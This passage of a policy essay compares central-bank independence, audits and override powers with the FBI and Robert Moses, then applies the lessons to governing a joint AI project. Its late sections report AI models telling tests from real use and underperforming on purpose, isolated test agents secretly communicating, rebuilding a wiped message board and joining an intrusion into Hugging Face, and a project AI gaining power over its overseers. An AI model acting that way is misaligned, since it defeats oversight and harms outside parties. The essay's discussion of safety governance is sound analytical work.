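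Kevin Warsh, before he became chair, proposed a way to keep some of both benefits. In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, he recommended that it publish transcripts of the meeting at which members decide, but not of an earlier meeting kept for free discussion. The bank adopted this, so its transcripts are only partial.

### What the auditors may not examine

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checks whether federal agencies' programmes work and are worth their cost. A 1978 law let it audit the Federal Reserve but excluded monetary policy decisions, the transactions that carry them out and dealings with foreign central banks. The GAO can examine how the Federal Reserve supervises banks, and in 2010 Congress also let it audit the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. Private accountants check that the figures in the yearly accounts are right, but they do not judge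 whether buying trillions of dollars of bonds was a good idea.

Andrew Levin, a former Federal Reserve economist, wants the GAO to review all the Federal Reserve's programmes (*Closing the Fed's Oversight Gap*, 2025). He estimates that the bond purchases cost taxpayers more than $1 trillion, and objects that no outsider has reviewed them. He has also found that the Federal Reserve's staff grew by about 20 per cent after 2010, while other large agencies shrank. Macroeconomic Policy Nexus' *Safeguarding Fed Independence* notes that there may be good reasons for this growth, but the public has no way of knowing.

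Levin points out that state auditors review the performance of the Bank of England and the ECB. This slightly overstates the scrutiny of the ECB, because its statute limits the auditors to examining how efficiently its management operates, which could include staffing but not interest rates.

Peter Conti-Brown objects that the public can see little of how the regional Federal Reserve banks choose and supervise their presidents, who cast five of the twelve votes on interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center summary of his study. Federal Reserve governors at least have to answer senators' questions in public before they take office.

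The Federal Reserve has long defended the exemption of monetary policy from GAO audits. Jerome Powell, then a governor, argued in a 2015 speech that the audits would expose monetary policy to political pressure. The GAO does much of its work at the request of members of Congress, so a senator who disliked a rate rise could ask for an investigation the following week. This is a good reason to exempt recent decisions, but a weak one to exempt decisions as old as the 2010 bond purchases. Delaying audits by several years, as the Federal Reserve does with the release of its meeting transcripts, would remove most of the danger. The Federal Reserve kept its independence after the GAO examined the 2008 emergency loans and criticised how the bank had handled conflicts of interest and awarded contracts.

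### Who should appoint the inspector general?

The Federal Reserve's chair appoints its inspector general. Levin notes that at every other federal agency with an operating budget above $5 billion, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, proposed a bill in May 2025 to apply the same process to the Federal Reserve. They accused the previous inspector general, Mark Bialek, of a "failure to appropriately address corruption", as Banking Dive reported. In October they and Senator Cynthia Lummis protested that his successor had contacted senators to argue against the bill, according to Orrick's *Bipartisan congressional letter questions Fed chair over inspector general's advocacy* (2025).

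That successor, Michael Horowitz, has since published a severe report on his own employer. Powell had asked him in July 2025 to investigate the renovation of the Federal Reserve's headquarters. His 120-page report of 29 September, Federal Reserve OIG's *Evaluation of the Eccles-1951 Renovation Project Management and Construction Costs* (2026), found that the board obtained its first construction estimate for the whole project from its contractor nearly four years after awarding the contract. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement*, explains that the board also never fixed a maximum price, which could have made the contractor bear some of the later inflation. Officials had blamed inflation for the extra cost. Horowitz agreed that inflation contributed but found that costs had risen faster than inflation, according to CBS News' *Fed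 watchdog finds no laws broken in $2.5 billion Fed renovations*. He found no sign of a crime.

Horowitz's inquiry is some evidence that an inspector the chair appoints can still embarrass the institution. The evidence is limited because Powell asked for the inquiry under heavy political pressure and was no longer chair when Horowitz finished. An inspector who wanted to keep a chair's favour might have been slower to start such an inquiry without being asked.

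The reform has a serious drawback. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate them. If the president had also been able to replace the Federal Reserve's inspector general, the finding that Powell had committed no crime might have come from someone who owed his job to Trump, who was demanding lower interest rates. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a similar dilemma. Internal overseers tend to be biased against the public, while external ones can make officials too afraid of being investigated.

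Wider powers for the GAO look like the better remedy. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term, so legislators would get their own information without giving the president a new way to pressure the bank. An evaluation office on the British model would also help, if it did not report to the chair.

### How Triborough's books and the FBI's files came open

Moses treated Triborough's records as private, and for decades no outside auditor told the public where its surplus went. The first serious alarm was about another of his jobs, slum clearance. In 1954 Senate investigators found that developers in one of his projects, Manhattantown, had been collecting rent from the slums they were supposed to replace. Reporters pursued the story for years, and Moses gave up slum clearance in 1960, but Triborough's records stayed private.

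Moses held so many posts that he made a mistake that gave Caro access to his papers. He had sent carbon copies of his letters and memos to the parks department, which he also ran, and a journalist who later worked there told Caro where they were. The copies helped Caro show how Moses had used fees, insurance and contracts to win support. Caro's book appeared in 1974, six years after Moses lost the authority, so it could inform the public but came too late to help anyone control him.

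The FBI designed its paperwork to defeat inspection. Agents who wanted to break into a building sent headquarters a request marked "Do Not File", which kept it out of the indexed records, so an overseer could have searched the central files without finding it. The field office kept its own copy in a safe until the bureau's inspectors next visited, then destroyed it.

In March 1971 activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies of its documents to newspapers. One document carried an unfamiliar code word, COINTELPRO, the name of the FBI's secret campaigns to disrupt political groups. Hoover ended the campaigns within weeks. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for documents explaining the word and obtained the first of them in December 1973. The Senate set up the Church Committee just over a year later.

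The committee found that the bureau had approved more than 2,000 COINTELPRO actions since 1956. In 1964 agents had sent Martin Luther King a tape of recordings from his hotel rooms and an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Headquarters held over 500,000 files on domestic intelligence. The committee also cited GAO research that measured the results of this work, which nobody outside the FBI could have done while Hoover was alive. Of some 17,500 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, about 1.3 per cent had led to a prosecution and conviction.

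After Hoover's death, his secretary Helen Gandy destroyed files from his office that she described as personal, and nobody can now check whether they were. The Senate set up a permanent committee to oversee intelligence in 1976, and the House did the same a year later. Both were a move from relying on complaints to routine inspection, for agencies whose targets usually do not know they have anything to complain about.

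## Override and repeal

Congress might have learned about COINTELPRO years earlier through regular inspection, but it would still have needed a way to stop it. Elected politicians can override a single decision and leave the body independent, or they can change or repeal the law that made it independent. The body becomes an ordinary government department if overrides are too easy, and voters can no longer fairly blame their legislators for keeping the arrangement if repeal is too hard.

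### The Coyne affair

James Coyne became governor of the Bank of Canada in 1955 and kept money tight to hold down inflation. Unemployment rose from 3.4 per cent in 1956 to 7.2 per cent in 1961, according to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*, and twenty-nine economists signed a letter calling for his dismissal. He also gave speeches attacking the government's deficit and telling Canadians they were living beyond their means.

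Coyne agreed in principle that elected ministers had the last word, and had said that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out the government's monetary policy should resign. But the law gave ministers no formal way to tell him what that policy was, and they found this convenient. Siklos (2008), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, quotes Donald Fleming as saying in 1956, when he was an opposition member, that a government was responsible for what the Bank of Canada did, and in 1961, when he was finance minister, that it had no power over the bank and no responsibility for it.

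Since ministers could not order a change of policy, they looked for personal fault in Coyne, much as Trump later did with Lisa Cook. In February 1960 the bank's directors had raised the governor's pension from $12,000 to $25,000 a year. A senior finance official was at the meeting, but ministers objected to the pension only when they wanted Coyne gone, more than a year later. On 30 May 1961 they asked him to resign. He refused, and in June they introduced a one-sentence bill declaring his office vacant.

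The House of Commons, where the government had a huge majority, passed the bill on 7 July. In the Senate, which the opposition controlled, Coyne (1961) told the banking committee that only Parliament could remove officials who held office "during good behaviour", because they had a duty to watch over the executive on Parliament's behalf. The committee then recommended dropping the bill and found that he "did not misconduct himself in office" (quoted in Coyne, 1961, *Statement by J. E. Coyne*). He resigned after the full Senate agreed.

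The government had replaced a governor without having to state what monetary policy it wanted. Siklos reconstructed the economic data that officials had at the time and concluded that the case against Coyne was "not proven". By his estimate, policy was too tight for about two quarters, after which the bank quickly loosened it. In June 1962 the government itself had to tighten monetary and fiscal policy in an emergency programme to defend the Canadian dollar.

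### Orders that everyone can read

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, took office on 24 July 1961 and a week later published his views on responsibility for monetary policy. Rasminsky thought that the bank should ordinarily be responsible, but that a government which disapproved of its policy had the right and the duty to direct it (Chant 2022, *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence*). He also proposed a procedure for giving such directions, which Parliament adopted in 1967.

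Under the current *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a specific written directive for a stated period, which the bank must obey. The government must publish the directive at once and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits. The governor can carry out the directive or resign over a stated difference of policy, and nobody has to accuse the governor of misconduct.

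A 1946 law let the Treasury give the Bank of England directions in the public interest. The *Bank of England Act 1998* exempted monetary policy from that power, but section 19, in the Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), restored a narrower version. The Treasury may direct monetary policy after consulting the governor, but only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, so a government that controls the House of Commons also needs approval from the House of Lords, where it often has no majority, to keep the order in force.

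The 1946 power still covers much of the bank's other work. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a comparison of American and British law, identifies four powers of direction over the Bank of England, including one to make it comply with Britain's international obligations. American law has no comparable procedure for interest rates, so in 1951 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to settle their dispute by negotiation.

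Australia's override grew out of the Depression, when the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, refused to lend the government the money it wanted for public spending, and the government could not overrule it. A Labor government created an override in 1945, and a Liberal one kept it when it set up the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1959, according to *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, a defence of the power by the pensioners' group CPSA. The treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board states its case in writing, and ministers can then have the Governor-General set the policy by order. The Act's 1959 text requires the treasurer to give Parliament the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement (Federal Register of Legislation, 1959).

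| | Canada | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Disagreement after consultation | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Disagreement after an attempt to agree |
| What the public sees | The directive | The order | The order and a statement from each side |
| Parliament's part | Receives it within about 15 days | Must approve it within 28 days | Receives it within 15 sitting days |

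West Germany allowed its government to delay the Bundesbank's decisions but not to override them. Federal ministers could attend meetings of the bank's council and propose motions, but they could not vote. If they asked, the council had to postpone a decision for up to two weeks, after which it could proceed as planned. No government ever formally used this right, which ended when the European Central Bank took over. The delay was long enough for a minister to argue with the council, but investors would have spent that time betting on the outcome.

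### Australia's change of mind

In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the government's power to override the bank. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a Senate committee report, the review argued that the power put the bank's independence at risk and that inflation had been higher in countries where governments intervened in monetary policy. The government introduced a bill to remove the power that November.

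Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, the committee's chapter of evidence, records a debate about the override. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, said that no government had ever used it, that similar countries had no such power, and that Parliament should hold it instead of ministers. A Treasury official listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union as places without an override. The list left out Britain and Canada, whose institutions are probably closer to Australia's than those of most places on it.

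Ian Macfarlane, a former governor, wanted to keep the override. He said using it was so politically demanding that governments would do so only in the rarest circumstances. Without it, a government that felt it had to overrule the bank in a crisis would rush a new law through Parliament. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that abolition could leave the bank less independent, because ministers who could not overrule it openly might pressure its board members in private. The dealings between Nixon and Arthur Burns suggest that this danger is real, although an open override does not prevent private pressure.

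The review's evidence about inflation does not settle whether to abolish the override power. Governments that regularly tell their central banks what to do are likely to have higher inflation, but a procedure that no government has used in decades cannot cause it. De Brouwer's point about Parliament is stronger. The British rule addresses it by requiring both Houses to approve an order, and Australia could have copied that requirement instead of abolishing the power.

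AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that the government eventually kept the override in a deal with the Greens, having already offered the same concession to the main opposition. The final law, Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024), removed only a subsection about keeping the government informed and put a new version elsewhere. Earlier in the negotiations, the Greens had wanted the government to use the override to force a cut in interest rates, but it refused.

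### Does an unused override do anything?

A minister who publicly overrules a central bank takes responsibility for the results. Chant notes that a directive would attract a great deal of attention and put the government on the defensive. It could also backfire. If a government orders a lower interest rate, lenders may conclude that it will tolerate more inflation, and so charge more for long-term loans, including mortgages.

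Susanne Lohmann showed in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) that an override can nevertheless be useful if the government faces a substantial but not prohibitive penalty for using it. Her model builds on Rogoff's strict central banker, who keeps inflation low but does too little about unemployment after a large shock. In normal times the banker and the government disagree too little for an override to be worth the penalty, so the banker sets policy freely. After a large shock, when the public most wants him to compromise, he does so to avoid an override.

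Suppose the government wants an interest rate of 2 per cent and the bank wants 5. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rate and the one it wants, and overriding the bank does it political damage, measured in the same units. The government overrides the bank only if the loss is greater than the damage, and the bank knows this. If the damage is 4, the government will tolerate a gap of up to 2 points, so the bank chooses 4 per cent.

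| Cost of an override | Gap the government will tolerate | Rate the bank chooses | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 points | 2.5 per cent | None |
| 4 | 2 points | 4 per cent | None |
| 16 | 4 points | 5 per cent | None |

The bank does almost what the government wants in the first row, compromises in the second and ignores the government in the third, but the government never uses its power in any of them. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of overrides whether the power is working, has made the bank servile or is an empty threat. In practice the bank would also have to guess how reluctant the government would be to override it, and any override would probably result from a wrong guess.

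No Canadian government had issued a directive to the central bank by 2022, but Chant cites John Crow, a former governor, as suggesting that ministers considered issuing one at least once. When a new government disagreed with Crow about inflation in 1993, it waited for his term to end a few months later and appointed someone else. This suggests that ministers avoid a directive when they have a quieter way to get what they want. In Australia, the government refused to order a rate cut in 2024, although an election was due within months and a cut would have been popular. The Australian override is therefore probably not an everyday means of pressure, but whether it would help in a real emergency is unknown.

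### The Bundesbank against Bonn

The government in Bonn could delay a Bundesbank decision by two weeks but could not override it. It could, however, have asked parliament to change the bank's law at any time. The bank's conflicts with the government show how much protection an ordinary statute gives.

Adenauer's attack of May 1956 came after the central bank had twice raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to other banks, from 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in little more than two months. The chancellor said that the increases would hurt ordinary people most, but his economics and finance ministers, Ludwig Erhard and Fritz Schäffer, had supported them, and this division made it harder for the government to put pressure on the bank. The bank did not begin to cut rates until September, when the boom was easing.

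The Bundesbank lost its most important dispute with the government, which was over monetary union with East Germany. On 6 February 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that he was ready to negotiate a union. The bank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, was in East Berlin that day, telling people that it would be premature. The bank then recommended exchanging East German marks for Deutsche Marks at two to one, with a better rate for small savings. The government chose one to one for wages, pensions and a larger amount of savings, because it wanted to stop East Germans from moving west in huge numbers and many of them had protested against the bank's proposal.

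Pöhl resigned the following year. The exchange rate for wages, followed by large pay rises, made much of East German industry uncompetitive, though many of its factories would have closed anyway. The Bundesbank could not undo the decision, but it still controlled interest rates. By July 1992 it had raised the discount rate to 8.75 per cent, partly because reunification had increased government borrowing and inflation.

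In the gold dispute of 1997, the government had the votes to change the law and still gave way. Finance Minister Waigel's plan looked like an accounting trick to get Germany into the euro, and he had lectured other countries about budget discipline. After a week of criticism at home and abroad, he agreed to wait until 1998 for the money.

Helge Berger and Jakob de Haan studied such disputes more systematically in *A State Within the State?* (1999). They examined the conflicts between the German government and its central bank from 1948 to 1973 and concluded that the bank usually did not give in. This contradicts the economists Bruno Frey and Friedrich Schneider, who argued in 1981 that the Bundesbank followed the government's wishes when the two were openly in conflict.

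Berger and de Haan's approach has the advantage of looking at actual disputes instead of statutes, but it can only count recorded disputes. If the bank sometimes gave way early to avoid a quarrel, as in Lohmann's model, their method would make it look more independent than it was. The period they study also ends long before the disputes of 1990 and 1997.

Most of the bank's defeats were over decisions that belonged to the government. In 1969, for example, it wanted to raise the value of the Deutsche Mark, but the cabinet controlled the exchange rate and refused until after the election. Kohl's monetary union was also a political decision, and the bank could only advise on it. The bank usually held out on interest rates and its own accounts, where the law protected it. This is how designed independence should work. Moses, by contrast, often got his way on decisions that belonged to mayors.

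### How hard is repeal?

| Body | What it took to end its independence | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| First and Second Banks of the United States | Nothing, because their charters expired after 20 years | A majority of Congress willing to renew, with the president's agreement |
| Bundesbank before the euro | An ordinary law | A majority of the federal parliament |
| Federal Reserve | An ordinary law | Either house of Congress, or the president unless two-thirds of both houses overrule him |
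| Triborough before 1968 | A state law and a settlement with the bondholders | The bondholders, through the courts |
| European Central Bank | A treaty change | Any member state of the European Union |

An institution is easiest to end when its charter has an expiry date, because legislators do not have to act. In 1811 the House of Representatives shelved the renewal of the First Bank's charter by a single vote, and the vice-president broke a tie against it in the Senate. Five years later, after the financial disorder that followed the War of 1812, Congress founded the Second Bank on similar terms.

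The Second Bank's supporters tried to renew its charter in 1832, four years early, hoping that President Andrew Jackson would not dare to refuse before an election. Jackson had called the bank a "hydra of corruption", as the Supreme Court recalls in its opinion in Cook's case. He vetoed the bill and won the election easily. In 1833 he dismissed a Treasury secretary who would not move the government's deposits elsewhere, and so took away much of the bank's business before its charter ran out in 1836.

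The court's majority blames Jackson in part for the banking panics between 1837 and 1907. Historians disagree about how much he contributed to the first of them, and the majority was arguing for an independent central bank. But the history shows a weakness of fixed expiry dates, since a bank's survival can depend on the politics of a single year. The bank also has a strong reason to win friends in Congress as the date approaches. The Second Bank lent money to legislators and newspaper editors, which gave Jackson some of his best arguments against it.

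The Federal Reserve nearly had the same problem. The 1913 law that created it gave its twelve regional banks 20-year charters, which Congress made indefinite in 1927. Without that change, the charters would have come up for renewal in 1934, soon after the worst banking collapse in American history.

The state could not count on Triborough's independence ending by a set date. In 1966, the authority's bond contracts had helped Moses defeat an attempt by the city's mayor, John Lindsay, to take over its surplus. When Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged the authority into the new transport agency, the bondholders' trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, went to court. The governor's brother David headed the bank. According to Caro, the two brothers settled the case in February 1968, and the bondholders received an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest. Moses had dropped his opposition to the merger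 because he expected an important position in the new agency, but he received only a consultancy.

New York paid the lenders to accept a change, so it never tested whether it could break its promise. A bond covenant offers limited protection because lenders care about repayment and will usually sell their consent, which lets a determined government pay to end the arrangement. But New York's governor had the unusual advantage of negotiating with his brother. With a hostile trustee, the state might have spent years in court or had to repay all the bonds first.

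The ECB's independence is much harder to repeal. All 27 EU member states, including those that do not use the euro, must agree to and ratify any change to the relevant treaty articles. Even a short and fairly uncontroversial amendment confirming that euro countries could set up a rescue fund took from March 2011 to May 2013. A simpler procedure exists for some technical parts of the ECB's statute, but it does not cover the bank's independence or main goal.

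### Must a promise be permanent to be credible?

The argument for entrenchment follows from the commitment problem. If a legislature can repeal a central bank's independence, people will believe the bank's promise of low inflation only as long as they expect the legislature to leave that independence in place. Making repeal harder should therefore make the promise more credible, and a treaty is about as hard to change as a law can be.

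However, central banks have earned a great deal of trust without such protection. A simple majority in parliament could have ended the Bundesbank's independence, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt reminded its council of this in 1978 when he wanted its support for a European exchange-rate system. Chant reproduces an index of legal independence in 2013 on which the ECB scores 0.80, Canada 0.48 and Australia 0.25. Australian inflation nevertheless averaged about 2.5 per cent from the early 1990s until the pandemic, within the target range of 2 to 3 per cent. An override and a law that parliament can repeal are therefore compatible with low inflation, although Australia might have needed more legal protection if its politicians had been less restrained.

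Tucker, by contrast, insists that the legislature must be able to recast the mandate. He accepts that politicians will sometimes need to act quickly, but his rules, which Money and Banking reprints, allow independence to be suspended during a disaster only through a formal and public legal measure, such as an override like Britain's or a new law. Both make interference visible, which seems to provide most of the credibility expected from entrenchment, because investors can see the government trying to change the rules and respond before it succeeds.

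Entrenchment is easier to justify for a treaty among many countries than for a national law. Germany gave up the Deutsche Mark on the understanding that the new central bank would be at least as independent as the Bundesbank. If a majority of governments could later change the terms, indebted countries might outvote a country with low debt and choose inflation to reduce the real value of their debts. The treaty therefore protects a bargain between states as well as a promise to investors. It also allows a single parliament to block a different mandate, even if the public in most of Europe wants one.

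The euro's founders could have protected the bargain and still left elected politicians more control. The treaty entrenches the goal of price stability without giving a number, so the ECB, rather than the European Parliament, had the power to change the inflation target in 2021. A better treaty would entrench the ban on instructions about interest rates and let elected politicians set the inflation target at fixed intervals. Canada's government and central bank renew their target by agreement, usually every five years. Euro-area governments would find it harder to agree on a number, so the old target would have to remain in force until they did.

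## Which decisions of a joint AI project could be independent

The euro treaty mainly protects one kind of decision, the setting of interest rates. A joint AI project would make at least six kinds of decisions. Its staff would test whether a system is safe and might have to halt a training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a model). Somebody would also have to decide when to release the model, which values to train into it, who gets the profits and access, and what armed forces may do with it.

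Tucker's seven conditions for giving power away produce different answers for each decision:

| Condition | Safety testing | Halting a run | Release | Model's values | Profits and access | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Settled public preferences | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Commitment problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
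| Reliable tools, outside experts | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| No big choices about distribution, values or power | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Legislatures can oversee it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Esteem for doing it well | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Governments would be tempted to break their promises on all six decisions, so the commitment problem does not help to choose between them. Which ones could be independent depends mostly on the condition about distribution, values and power.

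### Testing a system and halting its training

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes something close to an independent safety authority, though for a project run by the United States alone. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide whether to approve any training run that used computing power on a new scale and any research use of the finished model inside the project. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to politicians.

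Lawmakers could give such a board only a rough goal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody can yet make a similar calculation for a very advanced AI model. Companies' own promises can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without saying precisely what would trigger a pause.

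Hardly anyone wants an AI system to help terrorists make a biological weapon, or to escape human control. People disagree much more about how much risk to accept in return for new medicines or a lead over a rival country. Testers only have to estimate the risk, but a decision to halt also requires a limit on acceptable risk. Elected governments should set that limit, much as British ministers set the inflation target, and experts should judge whether a system has crossed it.

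Stopping a single training run is technically simple, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, but the decision to stop depends on tests that may be wrong. Deciding who counts as an expert is also hard. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they saw the danger. Whoever appoints the board will therefore partly decide how often it halts training.

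Board members would also struggle to earn respect for a good decision. If they halt a training run and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether they prevented one or wasted three months.

### Would governments keep a promise to halt?

Suppose the project and a rival are each training a system that tests suggest is dangerous. Each can halt or continue. The governments behind the project value the four outcomes as follows, and the rival sees things the same way from its side:

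| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Project halts | 3 | 0 |
| Project continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other does, the project and its rival each get one point more by continuing than by halting. Both therefore continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both halted. If the governments promise to halt, the rival can work out that they will want to break the promise.

Giving the decision to independent experts does not solve this by itself. If the experts halt the project whatever the rival does, the rival continues and gets 4, while the project gets 0. If the experts must instead halt the project when the rival verifiably halts, and let it continue otherwise, the rival gets 3 by halting and 1 by continuing, so it halts. Monetary policy differs because a government that binds itself to low inflation benefits even if no other government does. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke,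 Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty among AI companies and among countries, each of which can slow only its own work.

Such a conditional promise depends on each side being able to check that the other has stopped, and the methods for checking are immature. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate research programme to develop them.

The numbers also rest on the assumption that continuing is worth some risk. If a test shows that a system will probably escape control, the project should halt whatever its rival does. Its governments may then be tempted to doubt the test. Hastings-Woodhouse expects fear of being overtaken to push a project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when results are inconclusive. She notes that Anthropic, an American AI company, had a safety policy that let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. This pressure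 is the best argument for letting somebody other than the worried governments interpret the test results.

### Decisions for elected governments

Safety is only part of a decision to release a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the workaround.

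In a joint project, an order like this from the leading member would cut off the citizens of every other member. An independent tester could at least have told all the governments how serious the flaw was. But the model was also useful to people who defend computer networks, and weighing their needs against the risk is a political choice. The experts should be able to block a release on safety grounds, and governments should decide whether to release a model that passes, and to whom. The case for requiring both approvals is strongest when the project wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because the project could never take them back.

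The choice of a model's values also belongs to governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) leaves this choice to the member governments and suggests that they forbid the model to be loyal to any single country or person. Each government would be tempted to break that rule later in its own favour. Experts can test whether the model follows the published rules, which is a difficult question of fact.

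Profits and access involve a commitment problem at least as serious as the one over halts. While members are still building the project, they need other countries not to start rival projects or steal its models, so they promise those countries a share of the benefits. Once the project succeeds, the members need those countries much less. Forethought would give a share of the profits to outside countries "in good standing", but would also let the members decide which countries those are, so the members could easily avoid paying. Governments should choose the shares, but an independent trustee could pay them and rule on whether a country had broken the conditions. For similar reasons, the safety experts should not decide which industries get access first. Tucker likewise argues, in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, that central banks should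 not steer credit.

Decisions about military use fail nearly every condition for independence. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign entities, after the company refused certain contract terms. A federal court blocked the measures (Wilf-Townsend 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*). Neither a company nor a safety board has a democratic mandate to decide what an army may do. But if several countries own a system, no single country should decide its military use alone either. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that defence systems are the least likely to leave a public record and the most likely to do irreversible harm. They suggest that legislatures attach conditions to the funding.

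### Where the comparison with a central bank fails

A parliament can judge a central bank by the inflation rate, but AI safety has no equivalent measure. Suppose one board runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and a better board runs a 0.1 per cent risk. The worse board still has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years, against 99 per cent for the better one. After ten years without a catastrophe, a parliament would therefore know very little about which kind of board it had.

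*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts international banking rules, proposes a Capability Surge Index that would track how fast the leading developers are advancing. Safety requirements would tighten when the index rose. Outsiders might be able to check the index, but it mainly measures speed, and a project can build something dangerous even if it advances slowly.

An AI model can also behave differently because someone is testing it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell tests from real use and may deliberately perform badly on the tests. Economists don't have this problem when they measure prices, because prices don't fall when statisticians record them.

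Many outside economists can use published data to criticise a central bank, but a joint AI project might employ most of the relevant experts. If its members also banned training advanced AI elsewhere, outsiders could not repeat the project's experiments.

Much of the project's work would have to be secret. Money and Banking observes that closed meetings with foreign regulators already make a central bank's work on financial stability hard to monitor, and a joint AI project would work with foreign governments constantly. The Federal Reserve can publish its transcripts after five years because old arguments about interest rates do little harm, but a method for building a dangerous system might still be dangerous by then. Wilf-Townsend points out that a government can easily claim that a model is unfit for release without outsiders being able to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping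 the contents of a decision record secret where necessary, but always disclosing that the record exists.

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, whereas an AI project may have to act within days. The project may also need months to understand what it has seen. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how long each model takes to build and how long independent experts take to check it. If building takes four months and checking takes six, the checks fall two months further behind with each model unless the project waits for them.

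That traffic was part of a larger failure, in which around 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during tests found a way to communicate. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI at one point wiped the agents' message board, and they built another within days once testing restarted. Unlike the interest rate a central bank sets, the systems an AI project runs may disobey it, as a central bank's staff may.

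Tucker's case for relying on reputation is also weaker for AI agents. Törnberg notes that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure these agents, so concern for a good name may not restrain them as it does a central banker. He also warns that agents built on the same model may share its errors. If a project used ten copies of one model to check a system's safety, their agreement would be weak evidence that the system was safe.

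Finally, the product could give its holder power over the overseers. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) make this argument in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. The project must decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project may gain a huge lead. It might be able to automate most of the economy, raise an army and stop others from catching up. Governments outside the board would then have only the power it chose to return to them. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and it depends on progress being very fast and concentrated in one place. But even much weaker systems could matter by reducing the need for human cooperation. Hoover needed agents to break into buildings and write anonymous letters, and any of them could have refused or talked to a reporter.

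### Who should have the last word?

The best case for insulated experts is that nearly everyone else involved would want the project to continue. Ministers would fear a rival, investors would want revenue and researchers would want to see their results. A tester who depends on any of them will be tempted to find the system safe. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and others of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

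Some people would apply this kind of independence inside private companies. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the group that reviewed the safety of its models, and that the board relied on the same group for information. He proposed that the board ratify the appointments, that members be protected from dismissal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. These changes are sensible, and a company could make them without waiting for a treaty.

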